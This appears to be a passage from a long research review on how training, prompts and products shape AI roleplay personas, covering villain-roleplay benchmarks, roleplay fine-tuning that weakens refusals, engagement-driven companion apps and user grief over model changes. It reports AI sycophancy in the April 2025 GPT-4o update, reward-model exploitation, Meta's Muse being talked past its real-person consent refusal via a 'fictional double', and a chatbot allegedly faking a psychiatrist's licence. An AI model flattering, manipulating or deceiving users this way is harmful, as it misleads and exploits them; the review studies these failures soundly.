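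These results suggest that a new model may play Hanne differently from the start and may also shift her towards a different default as the conversation goes on. The evidence is indirect, since a person is unlikely to mirror a chatbot as closely as another chatbot does. The term "attractor" is slightly stronger than the study supports, because the researchers didn't disturb a settled conversation to see whether it would return to the same state.

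### Separating training from everything else

The 100-round tests can't show which kind of post-training keeps characters most consistent because, as in the memory tests, the released models differ in too many other ways. Comparing two sizes of model from one family removes some of these differences, but it mainly tests the effect of size.

Comparing a finished model with its base model comes closer to isolating the effect of post-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, the directions that separate characters were nearly identical in Gemma 2 and its base model. Pushing base models towards the assistant end of the axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. Both results fit the persona selection model. But this kind of comparison measures the combined effect of all post-training stages, so it can't show which stage caused a change.

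Reminders and capping don't change the model's weights, so their success doesn't show which training caused the drift. Reinforcement learning can reduce drift, as it did for the simulated patients that Abdulhai and colleagues trained, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a lack of such training caused the drift. An experiment that varies a single training stage could use the 100 rounds of interviews and tasks as its test. It should also include emotional conversations, since a stage that keeps Hanne consistent through a list of repairs might not keep her consistent when the user starts to talk about his divorce.

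## Tests of whether safety and staying in character conflict

In the 100-round tests, models refused more harmful requests as their characters faded. That suggests a model may have to give up some safety to stay in character. Some researchers have tested this by measuring whether safety training makes models worse at playing villains, and others by measuring whether roleplay training makes models less safe.

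### Heroes, egoists and villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a benchmark called Moral RolePlay from scenes in novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels, and the test set has 200 characters from each. Models received a profile and a scene and played the character. An LLM judge then listed the lapses and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). If $D$ is the sum of these ratings, $D_m$ the worst one and $T$ the number of turns the character speaks, the score is

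$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T$$

A character with eight turns and two lapses, rated 2 and 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 3.4.

| Moral level | Typical character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Means well, uses doubtful methods | 3.14 |
| Egoists | Puts their own interests first | 2.71 |
| Villains | Sets out to harm others, like Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

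Most of the drop occurs between flawed heroes and egoists, so models seem to have trouble portraying selfishness even without malice. Changing the wording of the prompt or letting models reason first made little difference. The bonus for length could matter more, because four extra turns add 0.6 to the score, equal to the whole gap between paragons and villains. Villains who simply spoke less would therefore score worse.

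Among the villains, hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters had some of the highest average penalties (3.55, 3.54 and 3.52). Yi and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards honesty and helpfulness. But villains described as loyal had an even higher average penalty, 3.74, though there were only 23 of them. Loyal paragons had a penalty of 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists. Since safety training doesn't discourage loyalty, the results for individual traits are weak evidence that safety training causes the problem.

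In one published example, a scheming fairy queen confronts a paranoid demon king. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression. Subtle manipulation may also be harder to write.

They also compared 18 models' villain scores with their ranks on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes for chatbot replies.

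| Model | Rank as villain | Rank in general chat |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1 |
| Hunyuan Turbos | 7 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 14 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 18 | 10 |

General chat rank is a poor predictor of villain roleplay performance. Yi and colleagues also argue that performance drops most in strongly safety-trained models, such as Claude, but they didn't measure how much safety training each model had received. Qwen3 Max came last, and its score fell more from flawed heroes to egoists (0.65 points) than Claude Sonnet 4.5's did (0.48). As in the earlier comparisons of released models, the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of safety training.

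### One model at three stages of training

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, after successive stages of post-training. Three characters acted out each scene, and a scene counted as immoral if at least two of them were immoral. The judge scored character fidelity, how human the characters seemed, and the quality of the story. The last column shows how much lower immoral scenes scored than moral ones on the average of the three scores.

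| Stage | Fidelity in moral scenes | Fidelity in immoral scenes | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.9 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| SFT, DPO, then RLVR | 15.2 | 7.6 | 6.5 |

DPO nearly halved character fidelity in immoral scenes. The overall score for these scenes still rose because the stories improved, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed that the model played villains less faithfully.

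This is good evidence that preference training can make a model worse at playing villains, at least in one model. It doesn't show that safety training is the cause, because preference data covers much more than safety. In Olmo 3, many pairs compare a strong model's reply with a weak one's. More than half of the gap existed before DPO, and SFT data can include refusals too. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model identically, except that the refusal examples would be left out for one.

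Jun and colleagues also edited the profiles. In two larger models, changing only a moral character's goal to an immoral one lowered the score by 12 to 15 points, and rewriting nearly the whole profile lowered it by 20 to 22. But the rewritten characters scored far below characters who had been immoral from the start (16 versus 30 in one model), so the edits probably also made the profiles less coherent. Edits in the other direction raised scores slightly, which suggests that morality had some effect of its own.

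Their remedy needs no training. At each token, the model computes its scores $z$ twice, once with the full profile and once with the immoral parts removed. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde z=z_{\text{full}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{full}}-z_{\text{cleaned}})$$

With $\alpha=1$, a word that scores 2 under the full profile and 1 under the cleaned one gets a final score of 3. Fidelity in immoral scenes rose from 6.4 to 14.4 in Qwen3 8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 in Mistral Small. A safety classifier flagged about twice as many of the immoral characters' lines as before, but still fewer than 1 in 140. Apparently, a model can play a villain much more convincingly without saying much that is dangerous. The models were talking to each other, though, and Jun and colleagues warn that a malicious user could exploit a more faithful villain.

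### Choosing as the character would

Staying in character can also mean making the character's choices. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas that set a role's values against ethical norms. The share of decisions that followed the role ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1, and only five models followed it more than half the time.

Lai and colleagues interpret this as a failure to act on the role's values. But GPT-4o had written those values to conflict with ethical norms, and most of the roles are ordinary jobs and hobbies. A trade compliance officer who reports a violation is doing her job. If a captain wanted to sail on time with a doubtful valve, Hanne would probably stop the ferry, and a benchmark with punctuality as her role's value would count that as a failure.

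Fine-tuning two small models on answers that followed the role made them choose the role more often in all eight categories of role. Their maths and general knowledge hardly changed. Lai and colleagues didn't include refusals in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether a model trained to put its role before ethics also becomes more likely to help with something harmful.

### How roleplay training affects refusals

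An assigned persona can weaken refusals even without training. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that both personas it tested sharply reduced refusals in one psychology task. Training a model to play a character can weaken refusals further. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train 95 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each on one character. The original model refused 98.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test. The 95 versions refused 74.8% on average, with large differences between characters.

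| Character | Harmful requests refused | Training lines marked as risky |
|---|---|---|
| Queen Catherine | 94.0% | 27.2% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% | 19.7% |
| Gaston, the conceited hunter | 44.7% | 41.3% |
| Freddy Krueger, the horror-film killer | 23.5% | 40.4% |

Earlier research had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so part of the average loss may have nothing to do with roleplay. That effect can't easily explain the difference between Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger. But a lower refusal rate may not mean an equal rise in harmful help. If Krueger answers a request for instructions with only a threat, the reply doesn't count as a refusal even though it gives no harmful help.

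Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, varied the share of villain dialogue in the training data for Llama 3 8B from 0% to 50%. As the share rose, scores for knowledge of the role and style improved, while scores on questions about offensiveness and bias fell. These safety questions were multiple choice, so they tested whether the model could recognise a bad reply rather than whether it would write one.

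Training on an evil character can also affect how a model behaves outside the role. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* reports stronger and more consistent misalignment after training on an evil character's replies than after training on incorrect advice. Training on the evil character left the model's general abilities intact, so a test of ability alone would not have revealed the misalignment.

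### Training a character without losing refusals

Zhao and colleagues proposed a remedy called SaRFT, short for safety-aware role-play fine-tuning. It first looks for risky training lines by comparing two prompts. One describes the character, and the other also tells the model to be unsafe. SaRFT marks a reply $y$ to a message $x$ as risky if the original model is more likely to write it under the second prompt:

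$$P(y\mid x,\ \text{character and unsafe instruction})>P(y\mid x,\ \text{character only})$$

Gaston's risky lines tended to be harsher and more exaggerated than his other lines.

The model learns from every line, but a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model on risky lines. The table shows average refusals across ten characters on three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary SFT | SaRFT | Share of the loss recovered |
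|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% | 56% |

Roleplay scores stayed within 0.3 points of those for ordinary SFT, although they measure overlap with reference replies and may not reflect how convincing a character is. When the researchers applied the penalty to randomly chosen lines instead, Llama refused 82.9% of requests. Much of the benefit therefore came from staying close to the original model, and choosing the lines by character added about four points. Even with SaRFT, Llama resisted jailbreaks less well than before roleplay training (62% against 79%). The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models used in many products.

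*The Rise of Darkness* trains models to write down, before each reply, how much weight to give to safety and to roleplay. The models learn to favour safety when a request closely matches a villain's speciality, such as a question to the Joker about bombs. With extra training on such cases, Llama 3 8B improved on both counts compared with SFT, from 0.55 to 0.65 for safety and from 0.59 to 0.63 for roleplay. In a Mistral model, safety rose from 0.65 to 0.72 but roleplay fell from 0.67 to 0.64. Safety and roleplay therefore don't always conflict, but the method improved both in only one of these two models.

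When safety is defined too broadly, making a character less convincing can count as making the model safer. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a character who thrives on chaos is asked about remorse and says that he never targets innocent lives for fun. They present this as the model becoming safer. But a villain who admits to enjoying cruelty gives nobody any dangerous information, so the change may only have made him less convincing.

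*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), a follow-up, reverses the approach by training a safe role into the model's weights to defend against jailbreaks. That could strengthen the default persona, but it doesn't settle how the same model should play a villain.

### Depiction, assistance and treatment of the user

A model can depict a cruel character, give harmful help in that character's voice, or treat the user cruelly. Much of the apparent conflict between safety and staying in character comes from failing to distinguish these behaviours.

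| Behaviour | Villain in a story | Possessive companion with a lonely user |
|---|---|---|
| Depicting cruelty | A kidnapper threatens a hostage | She plays a jealous wife in a scene the user asked for |
| Giving harmful help | He explains how to make a poison that works outside the story | She explains how to read the user's sister's private messages |
| Treating the user cruelly | He mocks the user for asking to stop | She accuses the user of abandoning her when he visits friends |

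Moral RolePlay mainly tests depiction, while refusal tests such as AdvBench measure assistance. A low score on one and a high score on the other don't prove that staying in character conflicts with safety. A story can usually include the depiction without the assistance. In one version of a scene in *The Rise of Darkness*, the Joker gives bomb-making instructions, and in another he talks about his philosophy and motives. The second version reveals at least as much about him without teaching the user anything that works outside the story.

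The possessive companion is a harder case because she tries to control a real person. When she accuses the user of abandoning her, he may cancel his evening with friends. A model that plays her more faithfully makes this worse, so the developer has to change the character. She could admit she is jealous and tell him to go anyway, or show jealousy only in scenes he has asked for.

An adult may knowingly want a jealous character, and banning jealousy altogether would rule out a lot of harmless fiction. The important questions are whether the character's remarks put pressure on the user's real decisions and whether the user can make them stop. A refusal test would miss this problem because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. A gentler voice wouldn't solve it, because the character can still gently make the user feel guilty, and warmth training also caused other problems.

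*Character-R1* recommends that roleplay systems detect when users become overly dependent. This is sensible, but it's only a recommendation, and it doesn't specify what the character should do after the system detects overdependence.

### When to break character

*RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models follow the rules of a role, includes a good example of written rules. Its character is a lich-king, an undead sorcerer. One rule asks for complete immersion, so that he treats even questions about the game as part of his world. Another tells the model to stay in character during fictional conflict but to de-escalate at once if any of these things happen:

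- The user says the safeword, "lantern".
- The user asks to pause or stop, or says they are uncomfortable.
- The user says they are under 18 or asks for milder content.
- The user shows real distress.

Mocking the user for setting such a limit is a clear breach, and so is treating the safeword as a weakness that the lich-king can exploit. When the role description includes the exit, a judge can count leaving the scene as following the description and doesn't have to lower the model's consistency score for doing the right thing.

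Hanne can stay in character through some serious moments. If a user tells her that his divorce has come through, she can be blunt and kind and ask whether his brother is around. She can also refuse a harmful request in her own voice, as long as the refusal is clear. Stepping out of character for every murder in a detective story would ruin the story without protecting anyone.

If the user says he is thinking about killing himself, the model should say plainly that it is an AI and urge him to contact emergency services, a crisis line or someone nearby. Offering, as Hanne, to take the next ferry over would be a false promise when he needs someone who can actually come. If it's unclear whether he is speaking for himself or a character, the model should briefly leave the story and ask. It should also break character when he seems to believe the fiction and is about to act on it, for example by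 travelling to Bergen to meet her.

How the model leaves the role matters too. If a lonely user confides in Hanne and gets a standard warning followed by silence, he may feel punished for speaking up. The model can stop playing Hanne and still respond to what he said, and it should keep talking to him while he looks for help.

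## What deployed products show

A company can run an A/B test on its chat product by giving a random group of users a new version of the model and comparing them with users who still have the old one. If the versions differ only in their training, the test can show how that training affected real conversations. But companies mostly run these tests to find out whether people keep chatting, which is a poor measure of whether a character stays consistent.

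### Selecting the replies that keep people chatting

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports the strongest public test of this kind, and one of the oldest. The researchers worked with the companion app Chai, which then used a version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J trained further on novels. Instead of paying people to compare replies, they labeled replies based on what users did. In the most successful version, a reply counted as good if the user continued the conversation and didn't press the button for a different reply. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict these labels. For each message, the chat model then wrote four replies, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest.

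The reward never changed the chat model's weights, but choosing among drafts can change a character on its own. Suppose 10% of the drafts for blunt Hanne are gushing and the reward model always gives those the highest scores. With four drafts per reply, users see a gushing Hanne 34% of the time, because that is how often at least one draft is gushing. With eight drafts, the figure is 57%.

The main test ran for 30 days. It compared three reward models with no reward model, and each version had its own group of new users.

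| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies users asked to redo | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points. The gains are relative, so if 10 in 100 users would normally be active on day 30, a gain of 30.3% means about 13 are. Because the groups were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the choice of replies brought people back. The label that lengthened conversations most increased retention least, so a company can't treat conversation length and retention as the same thing.

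Irvine and colleagues didn't measure persona fidelity, safety or users' wellbeing. A user may ask for another reply because Hanne sounded wrong, so the retry label probably carries some information about fidelity, but it also reflects everything else that annoys people. In most of the later experiments, the reward model received only the last 256 tokens, so it couldn't compare a reply with what Hanne had said an hour earlier. Doubling that window didn't lengthen conversations. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, so engagement also depends on things unrelated to character. The paper is the company's own account, and a few of its numbers are still the placeholder "X".

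### Later results from Chai and Meta

Chai later also trained its chat models for engagement. According to a timeline on its website, Chai used PPO in May 2023 to make chats less likely to end, then gained 20% in engagement from DPO in 2024 and 15% from GRPO in 2025. Another round of training began in November 2025, with the stated goal of increasing revenue and screen time. The timeline gives no methods or sample sizes, so these figures are only company claims.

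Latent Space, a technology podcast and newsletter, reports that Chai also cut its test cycles from three or four weeks to three or four hours. A test that short can't detect whether a companion chatbot becomes cloying after a month.

*Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes a slower measure, the share of users still active $k$ days after joining divided by the same share in a control group. Chai used it to assess blending, which combines several models with different training targets in one conversation. If two models took turns writing Hanne's lines, her voice might vary from one reply to the next, but this would affect retention only if it drove users away.

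Meta has published far more detail. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from Llama 3.1 and trained each version with SFT, a little DPO and then reinforcement learning. The main reward came from a model fitted to trained annotators' choices between replies, which took the character's instructions as input along with the conversation.

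In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The fourteenth raised how often people used the characters by 8.8% and how much active users used them by 11.2%. These gains don't all come from training the characters' conversation, because some versions also added features such as image generation. Two narrower tests isolate a training choice better:

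- Starting from the same model and data, GRPO raised how often people used the characters by 1.5% compared with an online form of DPO.
- Starting from the same model, reinforcement learning on recent conversations raised the amount of use by 10.6% compared with conversations from earlier versions.

These are among the clearest public links between a training decision and what users did, although neither test measured the persona.

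Nie and colleagues measured how often replies broke a character's instructions, for example by taking the wrong tone. In chats where testers mildly challenged the character, an LLM judge found violations in 26.6% of replies from the second version and 5.8% from the eighth. On a broader set of prompts, the rate fell less, from about 27% in the first version to 16% in the last. Most of the larger drop came before the public launch, so training on public conversations can't have caused that part. Nie and colleagues credit the annotators, who marked violations and rewrote bad replies. This is encouraging evidence that a company can train for engagement and persona fidelity together, but the study had no comparison model trained without those corrections.

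Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from roughly 45% to 60%. These figures average over many characters, most of whom may suit a more positive tone. The change could be a loss for Hanne, even if the average violation rate fell.

The amount of use fell by 2.9% with the twelfth version, even though the reward model's preference rate for it over its predecessor was 70.7% on users' conversations. The rate was only 43.7% on internal test conversations, and the new version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

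The emojis came partly from the reward model and partly from the chat model copying the style of earlier turns. Even when the researchers hid emojis from the reward model, the average rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps. A character's lapse can spread the same way. If Hanne gushes in one reply, the model can copy that style in the next.

Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so a model trained to predict these ratings learns to favour flattery. Meta therefore used the ratings only to help choose training examples, not in the reward for reinforcement learning.

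### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had used the same signal more directly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT's default persona noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company meant to improve the model's default personality but relied too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

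This can happen without any change to the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 2 points ahead. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and users' ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest reply leads by 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training starts to favor it. OpenAI didn't publish the actual signals or weights.

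OpenAI had evidence of a problem before the launch. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI put the users' preference ahead of the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. An A/B test that measures whether people like a reply is badly suited to detecting flattery, because flattery is meant to please them.

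OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which it says reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

This episode ties a persona change to a model update more firmly than most, since OpenAI could compare the two versions directly. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought each change might have contributed. It had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but no evidence of a broad effect. The experiments with simulated users make the reward a plausible cause, but OpenAI hasn't published a version trained with every change except that one.

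Afterwards, OpenAI said it would:

- treat personality, deception and similar behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations
- let users choose between several default personalities

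The first two most directly address what went wrong. They were commitments made within days of the rollback, so neither account includes evidence of how well they worked.

### Character.AI's training and restrictions

Character.AI, one of the best-known roleplay platforms, has released less about how training affects its characters. In *Character.AI's Kaiju*, Ellis (2025) summarises a company post about Kaiju, a family of models the company built itself. Their post-training involved SFT and reinforcement learning on user feedback, and an optional classifier checked for safety. The summary is second-hand and does not compare the characters before and after training. It may also be out of date, because AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* reports that the company was already changing what it builds on when it documented Kaiju.

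The same profile describes Lorebook, a feature introduced in 2026 that lets creators attach places, history and backstories to a character so that these details can carry over from one chat to the next.

Character.AI's best-documented safety change restricted access by age. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported the company's October 2025 announcement that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their chat time until then. Roth's *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats* (2025) reported that the company offered them structured, choose-your-own-adventure "Stories" instead. The ban reduced teenagers' exposure to the characters, but it doesn't show whether different training would have made the characters safer.

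Families sued Character.AI over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed in principle to settle several of these cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed a separate complaint that month alleging that Character.AI had marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. These are allegations, and an agreement to settle doesn't establish what caused the harm.

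Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* and the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reported. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to court papers described in Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. The service kept running while the company looked for a buyer, and a sale was expected by late November or early December. The company plans to wind the platform down if no buyer will continue it. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property, but that deal is separate from keeping the chats running.

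A buyer could also replace the model behind the characters. State attorneys general have asked for conditions that would stop a buyer from weakening safety measures or mishandling private conversations, according to CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case*. Those conditions would not necessarily preserve the characters users know.

### Muse and the fictional double

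A safety rule can also fail within a single conversation. Cole, in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (404 Media, November 2026), describes how Vanniall, an adult performer, tested Meta's Muse by posing as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention.

Muse agreed to play her in a friendly meeting. It refused to make her someone who never says no, explaining that this was especially unacceptable in sexual situations involving a real person. When she suggested it look up her professional work to decide what she would agree to, Muse refused again because her work didn't amount to personal consent. But it agreed to create a "fictional" version identical to her. The roleplay became sexually explicit, and the character went along with every advance.

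Muse gave a good reason for refusing, but dropped it when the label changed, even though it applied equally to the double. This is an inconsistency in the default persona's values, even if the character it played was consistent. The explicit content wasn't in itself a malfunction, since Meta allows Muse to have sexual conversations with adults.

One person's test, with help from a few others, can't show how often this happens or why. Muse may have learned in training to refuse requests that mention real people, but not requests that only thinly disguise them. Alternatively, the system prompt might contain a narrow rule about real people, or a filter might look for names. An outsider could measure how much the label matters by repeating the scene many times with the real name, the double and an unrelated invented woman. Only Meta could repeat that test with the system prompt and filters switched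 off.

### China's rules on human-like AI

Government regulation can change the personas of deployed products. China's rules on human-like interactive AI, which ChinaTalk describes as the world's first of their kind, took effect on 15 July 2026. They ban providers from manipulating users into emotional dependence, restrict minors' access and require companies to report to regulators. ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew some companion features in response.

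For someone attached to one of those companions, the withdrawal ended the persona more completely than any retraining could. A company may have found it cheaper to remove a side feature than to prove that the feature doesn't cause dependence, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the characters had been manipulative or couldn't have met the rules. That choice is harder for MiniMax, whose largest source of revenue is its character app, Xingye, known abroad as Talkie.

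A line that makes a user feel guilty can come from training, a character file or a scheduled notification. The source shouldn't matter under a ban on manipulation, but a developer who wants to fix the line needs to know where it came from.

### Finding the layer that failed

*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for their first visit each day. Apps without such rewards encouraged regular visits in other ways, such as sending notifications or expressing worry when the user had been away. If a persona such as Hanne writes "Where have you been?" after three days of silence, the model may have learned this from training that rewarded engagement, or someone may have written the message into the app.

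The table lists a test for each layer and the closest public example.

| Layer | What to change | Closest public example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Swap the model and keep everything else | OpenAI's rollback, and Meta's tests of two training methods |
| Prompt | Edit the instructions and keep the model | OpenAI's emergency change to ChatGPT's system prompt |
| Retrieval | Remove or replace the stored memories | OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, without figures |
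| Filter | Compare the model's draft with what the user saw | None in these companies' accounts |

A fix can work without showing which part of the system failed. OpenAI reduced sycophancy by changing the system prompt, even though the problem had appeared with a new model.

Outsiders usually have only the transcript, which may not show why a chatbot made a claim. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and gave a fake licence number, CBS News reported. If that is what happened, the character's creator may have described it as a psychiatrist, and the model may have invented the number to stay in role. The model might instead have made the claim without such a description, or repeated a claim from earlier in the chat. In each case, a filter could have caught the licence number but did not.

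To tell these apart, investigators would need the character file, the full prompt, the model version and the filter's logs. A company can be forced to hand over such records in a lawsuit, but they may never become public if the case settles.

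## What studies of users show

Researchers have analysed users' posts, surveyed users and run trials to study whether people grieve when a character changes and whether talking to it does them good. A/B tests can show that people come back to a character, but not these effects. The best-documented character changes are the companion app Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023 and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o.

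### Replika's update of February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic roleplay, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide and without warning. Companions that had flirted with users now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let users who had joined before February restore the old version.

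*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compares posts on Replika forums on Reddit from before and after the update. The study used automatic classifiers and word searches to analyze 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from January and February 2023.

| Posts in Replika forums | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 22.9 | 140.9 |
| Positive posts per day | 24.0 | 60.1 |
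| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the rise.

To look for evidence of mourning, two of the researchers read 100 posts that the classifier had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 connected it to a change in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing their Replika. Many users were clearly grieving, although the classifier had mislabelled about a third of the posts. Posts with mental health terms became five times as common but still made up fewer than 1 in 150. Forum posts also can't show how many of Replika's users suffered.

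Some of the anger came from customers who had lost something they paid for. Replika also seems to have made the change with filters, not by retraining its model, so the episode is evidence about how users react to losing a persona, whatever the cause.

### Comparing a companion with other losses

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing their companion and several other things they valued. On a 100-point scale of mourning, a pet scored 74.8, Replika 64.0 and a favourite brand 46.6. Replika also scored higher than the user's favourite app, car, voice assistant and game character. But users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their favourite app (75.4) as at losing Replika (74.9). Losing a companion seems to differ from losing an app more in grief than in disappointment. The survey didn't cover other companion apps, and the researchers recruited participants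 from Replika's official forums, where devoted users gather.

Two experiments then recruited people who had used various companion apps. Each participant read about one imaginary update and rated how much they would mourn their original companion.

| Experiment | Imaginary update | Mourning out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First (320 people) | No change | 8.5 |
| | The companion turns cold | 50.6 |
| | It turns cold, but the user can restore the old version | 39.0 |
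| Second (302 people) | No change | 13.9 |
| | It understands language better | 21.4 |
| | It can also talk to, and love, many other users at once | 40.0 |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that a change of character causes the reaction, but people may react differently to a story than to a real loss. The option to restore the old version reduced mourning, but mourning was still well above the level seen when there was no change.

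Participants agreed that better language understanding was a technical improvement, but they also felt that the companion's identity had changed. If an app moves Hanne to a more capable model, some users may feel they have lost her even though she does nothing worse than before. However, this kind of update had a small effect on mourning, at 7.5 points.

### GPT-4o's replacement and retirement

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, but protests under the hashtag #keep4o made OpenAI restore the older model. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the product could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, so the persona could change too. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

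*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, examines 1,482 English posts from the first protest. The posts used the hashtag and came from 381 accounts on X over nine days in August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it as a tool, and some did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's codes.

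Some of these users felt that a persona they had named could exist only on the old model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Copying Rui's description and memories to GPT-5 would not have satisfied this person. By contrast, Lai cites research by Banks in which some users of the companion app Soulmate tried to recreate their companion on another service after the app shut down.

Lai also used word lists to test whether losing the choice of model turned private grief into public protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than other posts to include demands for rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. Lai's view that the loss of choice acted as a catalyst is plausible, but complaining about having no choice is close to claiming a right to choose, so overlap between the categories may explain some of the association.

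Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% the style or quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal substitute. Only 11% cited personalised help or a shared history. Users may have missed how the model behaved more than what it remembered about them, although it is hard to separate a relationship from its history. The classification is also provisional. So far, Wu has compared only the labels for reasons with a human coder's, using one coder and 200 posts.

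Users who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had little reason to post under #keep4o, so neither study can estimate how many users minded it. Accounts also averaged about four posts each in Lai's sample and ten in Wu's, so a few frequent posters can shift the percentages.

Users may also have misjudged what had changed. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, concludes that empathy had not changed. They could still have noticed a real difference in phrasing or caution and described it as coldness.

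### The MIT and OpenAI trial

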